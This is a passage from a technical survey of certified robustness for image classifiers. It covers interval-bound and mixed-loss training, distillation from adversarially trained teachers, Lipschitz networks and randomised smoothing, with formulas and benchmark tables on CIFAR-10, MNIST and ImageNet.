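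Mao and colleagues measured the strength of this regularisation by propagation tightness, which is the true half-width divided by the half-width from interval bounds, computed using a locally linear approximation of the network. Tightness is 0.5 in the example. It is close to 1 in networks trained on intervals alone, so training has removed most of the cancellation. At small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods that left tightness lower always had higher certified accuracy, and the best had a tightness near zero. This pattern did not hold at larger radii, where all the networks were tighter and methods with similar tightness differed in certified accuracy.

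Inactive ReLUs are a less convincing explanation for the lost accuracy. Interval training permanently switches off many ReLUs, which researchers had assumed was harmful. But on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, two newer methods switched off even more ReLUs than interval training, yet had higher clean and certified accuracy.

### Mixing the two losses

Since the adversarial loss is too low and the interval loss too high, recent methods aim between them.

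SABR first attacks the input, then computes interval limits over a small box near the altered input. In the small network at (0.6, 0.2), the attack lowers x₂ to 0.08. The box with x₁ from 0.54 to 0.66 and x₂ from 0.08 to 0.20 has half the full radius, contains this point and stays inside the perturbation set. Its interval limit on f is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04, which is between the limit of −0.08 for the full box and the true minimum of 0.16. The size of the box determines the strength of the regularisation. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues used a tenth of the full radius when that radius was 2/255 and seven tenths when it was 8/255.

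TAPS divides the network instead of the perturbation set. It computes intervals for the early layers to get a box of possible intermediate values, then runs PGD within that box on the later layers. The intervals overestimate the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same with SABR's smaller input box.

MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL\text{-}IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

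This weighted loss comes from 2024 work by De Palma, Bunel and co-authors on "expressive losses", which they defined as losses that can move continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss. With a weight of α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.675. The best α depends strongly on the radius. In CTBench, it was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. As α falls from a high value, clean and certified accuracy both rise until some point, below which clean accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy drops sharply.

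None of these mixtures is guaranteed to exceed the worst-case loss, so a low training loss proves nothing. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier that runs after training, and its precision matters far more for the mixed methods than for pure interval training. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in three ways:

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound |
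|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Interval bounds certify almost none of the MTL-IBP network's predictions, but branch and bound certifies more predictions for this network than for any other here. Even a little interval regularisation leaves few undecided ReLUs for branch and bound to split. In the MTL-IBP network, between 1.5% and 3.4% of the units were undecided for a typical image.

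### What equal tuning showed

CTBench tested all these methods with one network design, one verifier and comparable tuning. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks had these results:

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Adversarial, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
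| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At a radius of 2/255, mixing the losses clearly helps. MTL-IBP improves on pure interval training by 11 percentage points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, five of the six certified methods are within 0.3 points of one another in certified accuracy, about as much as the results vary between random seeds. MTL-IBP's gain at this radius is in clean accuracy, but its network is still 24 points less accurate on unaltered images than the PGD-trained one.

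As with semi-supervised learning, tuning the older baseline fairly reduced the newer methods' advantage. In earlier published results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the certified error of interval training was 8.15% higher than that of the best newer method. In CTBench it was 2.48% higher.

Adversarial and certified accuracy are very close for the certified networks. At 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 percentage points to MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, because attacks succeed on all the other uncertified images. Better verification would therefore help these networks little, and further progress depends on training. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, none of the six networks could be certified on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 766 if their failures were independent.

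Two entries for PGD training need caution. The certified accuracy of "about 0%" rests on ten images, and the verifier ran out of time on all of them. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested his own PGD-trained networks of the same design on the first 500 test images. He certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but 17.4% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, at 1/255.

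The adversarial accuracy of 35.93% at 8/255 also seems low. Mao and colleagues noted that SABR exceeded it, but De Palma's PGD-trained network reached 41.62% under AutoAttack, and a newer form of adversarial training reached 42.48% in CTBench itself. At this radius, certified training still produces networks that resist attacks less well than adversarial training does. The large networks trained on generated images reach over 70%, but nobody has certified networks of that size by these methods.

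### Certified training as an empirical defence

Certified training may still be useful when the only goal is resistance to attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether it could prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in single-step adversarial training. They had reason to expect that it could, because networks trained with more attack steps had lower interval losses, even though their training objective did not involve intervals.

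They added interval terms to single-step training and tuned them for accuracy under AutoAttack instead of certified accuracy. Besides MTL-IBP, they used Exp-IBP, which multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

$$L_{\mathrm{Exp\text{-}IBP}} = L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha} .$$

This form works better for deep networks, where the interval loss can be very large. In an untrained 18-layer network of the kind common in research on single-step training, the loss was more than ten billion times as large as in the seven-layer network.

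They also proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that needs less computation because it takes one pass through the network and ignores how the ReLUs narrow the intervals. It starts with a width of 2ε for every pixel, multiplies the widths by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, and adds the total at the output to the loss. In the small network, this total is 0.96, the width of the interval from −0.08 to 0.88. A strong L1 penalty on the weights did not reduce the interval loss nearly as much, so ForwAbs does more than keep the weights small.

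All three methods prevented the collapse of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and at 24/255. They also beat five-step PGD training at 24/255, in less time, when used with the 18-layer network and N-FGSM, a single-step attack with added noise. But they caused a large loss of robustness at 12/255, where N-FGSM worked without them. De Palma and colleagues had tuned the penalties at the largest radius, and tuning them separately for each radius reduces this loss.

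With a seven-layer network and a longer training schedule, they obtained these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD, five steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, ten steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
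| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

Pure interval training, which uses no attacks, gave the most robust network at 24/255 on CIFAR-10. Its lead over ten-step PGD at 16/255 is within the margin of error. But a robust accuracy of 16.73% is of little practical use when random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, and tuning for robustness at such large radii lowered clean accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-100, multi-step PGD training was better throughout. On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse by itself, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255.

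The experiments therefore support a narrow use of interval penalties, as a cheap safeguard for single-step training at large radii on easy datasets.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, both on unaltered images and under attack. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of this advantage by knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same design as the student, and an interval term keeps the student certifiable.

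De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the networks' features, the values that enter the last layer. Let t_i be the teacher's i-th feature for the unaltered image. For the student, CC-Dist takes a range from l_i to u_i by mixing its feature under attack with the interval limits on that feature. It then penalises whichever end of the range is further from the teacher's value:

$$\sum_i \max\bigl\{ (l_i - t_i)^2,\; (u_i - t_i)^2 \bigr\} .$$

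CC-Dist adds this penalty to the loss of CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that averages the margins instead of the losses. The mixing weight α is the same in both terms. De Palma compared the two methods, averaging over six runs:

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
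| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |

Distillation improved all three measures at the small radii, even though the teachers were themselves hard to certify. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was statistically clear. A teacher trained without any attack worked less well, so the student benefits from the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy.

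AD-CERT, by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, imitates the teacher's output probabilities and leaves the interval loss as it was:

$$(1-\alpha)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\bigr) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

PGD finds the alteration δ by attacking the student. The first term has the form of VAT's smoothness penalty, but its target comes from a fixed, already trained network, as in robust self-training.

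Melis and colleagues argued that such targets are easier to fit than labels. With a true label, the loss keeps falling however large the true class's margin grows. A teacher that gives the true class 0.9 and another class 0.05 sets a finite target for the margin between them, log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. An interval loss on the same network discourages large margins, because larger scores usually need larger weights. A finite target may therefore reduce the conflict between the two loss terms. This explanation is plausible, but Melis and colleagues did not test it separately.

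AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. These are the highest for ReLU networks in the paper's comparison, although a network designed to limit its sensitivity had reached 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT improved on CTBench's MTL-IBP results by less than 0.7 points, and the MTL-IBP result at 2/255 had a standard deviation of 0.37 across seeds.

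Melis and colleagues also ran CC-Dist in their own setup, with the same teachers and verifier as AD-CERT:

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
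| | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy, while AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy. The 5.4-point gap in certified accuracy at 2/255 overstates the difference between the methods, because De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43% on the same measure. Melis and colleagues used settings chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledged that tuning CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

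With both methods, certification still reduces clean accuracy at larger radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AD-CERT student had a clean accuracy of 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for its teacher.

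## Guarantees from limits on a model's sensitivity

Interval bounds follow one perturbation set through the network, so a verifier has to recompute them for every input. Other proofs limit how fast the network's scores can change anywhere, so the guarantee for each input follows from scores the network already computes. A related limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change gives a guarantee for a form of adversarial training, but only for its average loss.

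### The Lipschitz certificate

Write z(x) for the list of class scores that a network gives an input x. The network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K for which

$$\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \delta .$$

If K = 1, the scores never move further than the input does.

Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3. To change the answer, an attacker has to close the gap of 2. The smallest change that does so lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1, and its L2 size is √2, or 1.41. With K = 1, the input must move at least 1.41 to cause it, so no smaller perturbation can change the prediction. In general, the certified radius is

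$$\frac{\text{gap between the top two scores}}{\sqrt{2}\,K} .$$

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes a single evaluation of the network. Branch and bound, by contrast, can run for many minutes on one image. If K instead measures the largest change in any score under an L∞ limit, the √2 becomes 2, because the attacker can move both scores by the full amount.

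The size of the gap is uninformative without a known K, because multiplying all the scores by 50 multiplies both the gap and K by 50 and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with K = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

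### Why a product of layer norms is loose

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights stretch any input. ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, K. Szegedy and colleagues used such bounds in 2013.

The product of the layers' norms equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is carried into the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

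Multiplying the layers' norms overestimates a network's Lipschitz constant, and the error compounds with depth. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a 110-layer linear network whose true constant is about 235. The product of its layer norms is about 10¹⁰, which would make every certified radius about 40 million times too small. Computing the exact constant of a nonlinear network is NP-hard, so there is no quick way to remove the error after training.

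### A local bound and a matching penalty

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can underestimate a model's robustness at a given input, because it measures the steepest slope anywhere. An ideal robust classifier's scores would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes. Its Lipschitz constant would reflect only those sharp changes, which may be far from the input.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore bounded the slope only within a distance R of the input. If c is the predicted class, they proved that the prediction cannot change within a radius of

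$$\max_{R>0}\; \min\left\{ R,\; \min_{j\neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R} \|\nabla z_c(y) - \nabla z_j(y)\|_*} \right\} .$$

The fraction divides each gap by the fastest rate at which it can shrink nearby. Suppose the gap is 2 and its steepest slope is 3 within a distance of 0.25, 4 within 0.5, 8 within 1, and 20 anywhere. Choosing R = 0.5 guarantees a radius of 2/4 = 0.5. Choosing R = 0.25 guarantees only 0.25, because the slope bound applies only within that distance. Choosing R = 1 guarantees 2/8 = 0.25, and using the global slope guarantees 2/20 = 0.1.

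Hein and Andriushchenko measured the improvement on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The table gives the guarantee from the global constant as a share of the local one, averaged over test images:

| Regularisation in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 22% |
| Dropout | 48% | 13% |
| Weight decay | 68% | 24% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 21% | 17% |

The Cross-Lipschitz penalty in the last row is their own. It is a gradient penalty on the differences between class scores instead of on the loss:

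$$\frac{1}{nK_c^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{l,m} \|\nabla z_l(x_i) - \nabla z_m(x_i)\|_2^2 ,$$

where n is the number of training inputs and K_c the number of classes. Adding the same function to every score changes neither this penalty nor the cross-entropy loss, which is sensible because it doesn't change any prediction.

On MNIST, the penalty improved the guarantees with similar or better test error. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees were not significantly better than with other regularisers. This may be because the penalty, like other gradient penalties, acts only at the training inputs, whereas the guarantee depends on the steepest slope around a test input. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected instead that their simple network was too inaccurate on CIFAR-10 to show a benefit.

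They could compute guarantees only for networks with one hidden layer, because the number of paths through a deeper network grows too quickly. They tested a 32-layer network with attacks instead. Successful attacks needed perturbations two to three times as large when the network was trained with the penalty as when it was trained with weight decay or dropout, but the penalty slightly raised test error and made training take ten times as long.

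### Layers that preserve length

Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid the loose product of layer constants by fixing each layer's constant at 1. They can do this by dividing a layer's weights by their spectral norm, but the layer then shrinks every direction except the most stretched one. If each of ten layers halves a direction, less than a thousandth of its original size remains, so the network's true constant may be far below 1 and its score gaps small.

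An orthogonal weight matrix W, for which WᵀW is the identity matrix, preserves the length of every input. The product of the norms is then exactly 1, and nothing shrinks. There are three main ways to keep the weights orthogonal:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pulls the weights towards orthogonality. It rarely reaches it exactly, so K is only roughly 1.
- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which for a layer with two inputs is a rotation by an angle that training can choose freely.
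- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at every step.

ReLU partly undoes this by shortening its input. For example, it turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort their units' values in pairs, which reorders the values without changing the length. Brau and colleagues report a proof that networks built with such sorting can approximate any function with K = 1 and a single output. They also report a more recent proof that ReLU networks can do the same if each layer adds its result to its input. Neither proof covers networks with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

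Convolutions, which apply one small table of weights at every position in an image, are harder to make orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its table has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The proof treats opposite edges of the image as adjacent. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned convolutions. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position, and mixes them again.

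A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not make the gaps between class scores large, so training has to widen them. A common method subtracts √2ε, the gap needed to certify an image at radius ε, from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. For a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, it subtracts about 0.2.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

LipNeXt has the strongest recent results for networks of this kind. Hu and colleagues compared it with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025. All radii are L2 limits, and "generated" means that training also used images from a diffusion model:

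| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Training images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | Original | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | Original | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Original | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | With generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
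| LipNeXt | 512 million | With generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt was less robust than the smaller model at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attributed this to robust overfitting. Adding generated images helped, as it does in adversarial training.

These figures are not comparable with certified accuracies under L∞ limits. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the same small amount produces a perturbation with an L2 norm about 55 times that amount, so an L2 certificate of 108/255 covers every L∞ perturbation only up to 1.9/255. LipNeXt and MTL-IBP are each stronger on the perturbation set they were designed for. LipNeXt's 55.8% is lower than the 64.41% that MTL-IBP reached at an L∞ radius of 2/255, but an L∞ certificate of 2/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 2/255.

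On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, the second of which is common in research on smoothing by noise:

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Training images | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, for 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | Original | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Original | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
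| BRONet | 86 million | With generated | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | Original | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | Original | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The gain of eight percentage points at radius 1 is over LiResNet, an older network with about a fortieth of the parameters. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. The table therefore does not show how much of the progress comes from the design. The design does seem to let larger networks perform better, which earlier Lipschitz designs mostly failed to do. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times as wide.

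Transformers, the design behind most language models, have not benefited because their standard attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so their outputs can change at an unlimited rate and no finite K exists. Researchers have built attention layers with a finite K, but Delattre and Cao note that the bound for one leading version still grows with the length of the input. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable with those of convolutional networks.

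### Errors in the certifier

The certificate is proved for exact numbers, so errors in software can invalidate it. Certifiers often estimate spectral norms by power iteration, the method VAT uses to find its perturbation. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if those certificates were all correct.

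Rounding can also make a certificate false. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from a certifier that was formally verified and computed exactly, because it analysed a network with exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its numbers. An adversary who controls the weights could exploit this difference for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on how much rounding can change the scores. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save computation, so its guarantees depend more than most on how rounding is handled.

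### Adversarial training with a cost on movement

PGD training has no guarantee because its inner maximisation can miss the worst perturbation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, changed the problem so that gradient steps reliably find the maximum. The attacker may move an input any distance but pays for the movement. With half the squared distance as the cost and γ as its price, the training loss becomes

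$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x,y) = \max_{x'} \left[ L(\theta,x',y) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2 \right] .$$

A high price keeps the attacker close to the original input, while a low one permits large perturbations.

Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its input gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The loss then curves upwards by at most β in any direction. The cost adds a downward curvature of γ in every direction, so if γ is greater than β, the objective curves downwards everywhere and is strongly concave. It therefore has one peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly from any starting point.

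For the two-class model with weights (3, 4), the loss's upward curvature is at most ‖w‖²/4, so β = 6.25. With γ = 25 and an input on the decision boundary, where the loss is 0.693, the attacker does best by moving the input 0.13 towards the wrong class. This raises the loss to 1.076 and incurs a penalty of 0.217, so φ = 1.076 − 0.217 = 0.859.

Each training step works as in PGD training, except that gradient ascent runs on the loss minus the cost. There is no need to return the input to a perturbation set, because the cost already penalises large changes. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. For smooth losses with γ above β, Sinha and colleagues proved that training converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the robust objective is zero, at the usual rate for ordinary training.

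### The bound on average loss

The guarantee covers every distribution of inputs near the original one, as measured by Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the space of possible images, this distance is the smallest total penalty for reshaping one pile into the other. Moving a grain adds its weight times a penalty for the distance it travels. Sinha and colleagues set an infinite penalty on changing a label, so only the images can move.

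If the cost of moving an image is half the squared distance, moving every image by 0.1 has an average cost of 0.005, and so does moving one image in a hundred by 1 and leaving the rest alone. The attacker can therefore divide one budget among all the inputs, as in Xu and colleagues' theorem on support vector machines.

Let P̂ be the set of n test examples, treated as a distribution, and W the Wasserstein distance. For any budget ρ and any price γ,

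$$\max_{P:\,W(P,\hat P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[L] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_\gamma(\theta,x_i,y_i) .$$

However the attacker moves an input, its new loss is at most φ plus γ times the cost of the move. The average cost over all inputs is at most ρ, so the average loss is at most the average φ plus γρ.

Suppose every test input were like the one in the example, where the attacker used a budget of 0.217/25, or about 0.0087. The bound at that budget is 0.217 + 0.859 = 1.076, exactly the loss the attacker achieved. At a budget of 0.02, enough to move every input by 0.2, the bound is 1.359, but moving them all that far gives a loss of only 1.313. The bound is tightest at the budget the attacker chooses when the penalty weight is γ.

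A second version covers the distribution the data came from, not just the test examples. It adds an error term that shrinks with more training examples but grows with the network's complexity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that this term may be too large for practical use in security.

### What the bound covers

The bound applies to the average loss, so it cannot certify any particular prediction, but it does limit how many can be wrong. Every wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693. If the bound is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.693, or 14.4%, of predictions can be wrong under any attack within the budget. The limit also holds for an attacker who can move each input only within a fixed radius, because such an attack stays within the shared budget.

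The quick search for the maximum needs a smooth loss. A ReLU network has no finite β because its slope jumps, and Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation is then NP-hard. They used ELU, a smooth activation function, instead. If gradient ascent stops before reaching the maximum, the computed φ is too low and the bound may be false.

Even with a smooth network, γ has to be large enough to make the search strongly concave. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues chose a γ for which the search was strongly concave on 98% of the training images. Every model they trained kept a clean accuracy of at least 99%, and the one trained with their method withstood PGD attacks better than those trained with FGSM or PGD at a matching L2 radius. When they halved γ to allow larger perturbations, strong concavity failed on more than 10% of the images, and the models performed more alike.

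The method also works better with L2 costs than with L∞ ones. Subtracting a squared L∞ norm does not make the objective curve downwards in every direction, so the proof that gradient ascent finds the maximum no longer applies. Networks trained with FGSM or PGD under an L∞ limit were more robust to large perturbations, especially L∞ ones, than the network trained with the L2 cost.

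## Guarantees from averaging over random noise

Lipschitz networks get their guarantee by restricting every layer, which rules out many designs. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, and needs no knowledge of its layers. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input barely affects the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often each answer appears.

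### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, using inequalities from research on data privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that such a proof can give. Write f for the original classifier, the base model, and η for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under this noise:

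$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c] .$$

Suppose the most likely class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. Then no alteration with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can change g's answer. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In practice, researchers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

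With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Raising p_A to 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and lowering it to 0.6 gives 0.13. Doubling σ doubles the radius if p_A stays the same, but more noise usually makes the base model less consistent.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 194.

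### Why the radius holds

The proof assumes nothing about the base model except how often it returns the winning class A under noise. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too, and the proof must bound how far the probability of A can fall.

The worst base model for the defender returns A on the points with the lowest ratio of likelihood after the move to likelihood before it, and another class everywhere else. This ratio depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ, so the worst model has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, confirms this.

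Along that direction, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. For A to have probability p_A at the original input, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away. Moving the input towards it by ‖δ‖₂ leaves A with a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) .$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a move of 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the vote, and a move of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%.

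The radius is tight, meaning that any larger radius would fail to hold for some base model with the same probabilities. For a linear base model, it equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. A neural network's boundary is not flat, so the true radius may be larger, but the vote doesn't provide enough information to prove it.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derived the same theorem from a limit on sensitivity. If q(x) is the probability of class A under noise, then Φ⁻¹(q(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so smoothing gives any base model a known Lipschitz constant. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 2. Class A keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(q(x)) falls from 1.28 to zero, which again gives a radius of 1.28/2 = 0.64.

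### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples. Their certification procedure runs as follows.

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which is too high with a probability of at most α.
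4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose the classifier assigns the candidate class to 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies and α is 0.001. The lower bound is then about 0.90, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is again 0.64. The procedure can abstain even when one class is much more likely than any other. If the top class has a probability of 0.4 and no other class exceeds 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.26, but the simplified one gives none because it requires a top-class probability above 0.5.

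The failure probability α applies to each input separately. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten. Cohen and colleagues therefore called their results approximate certified accuracies, and found that correcting for the possible errors makes a negligible difference.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), because a slightly lower probability could have produced the same result by luck. For α = 0.001, the largest provable radii are:

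| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Certificates close to the cap also require almost all the copies to agree. For example, a radius of 3σ can be proved from 10,000 copies only if at most three disagree.

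### Training the base model on noise

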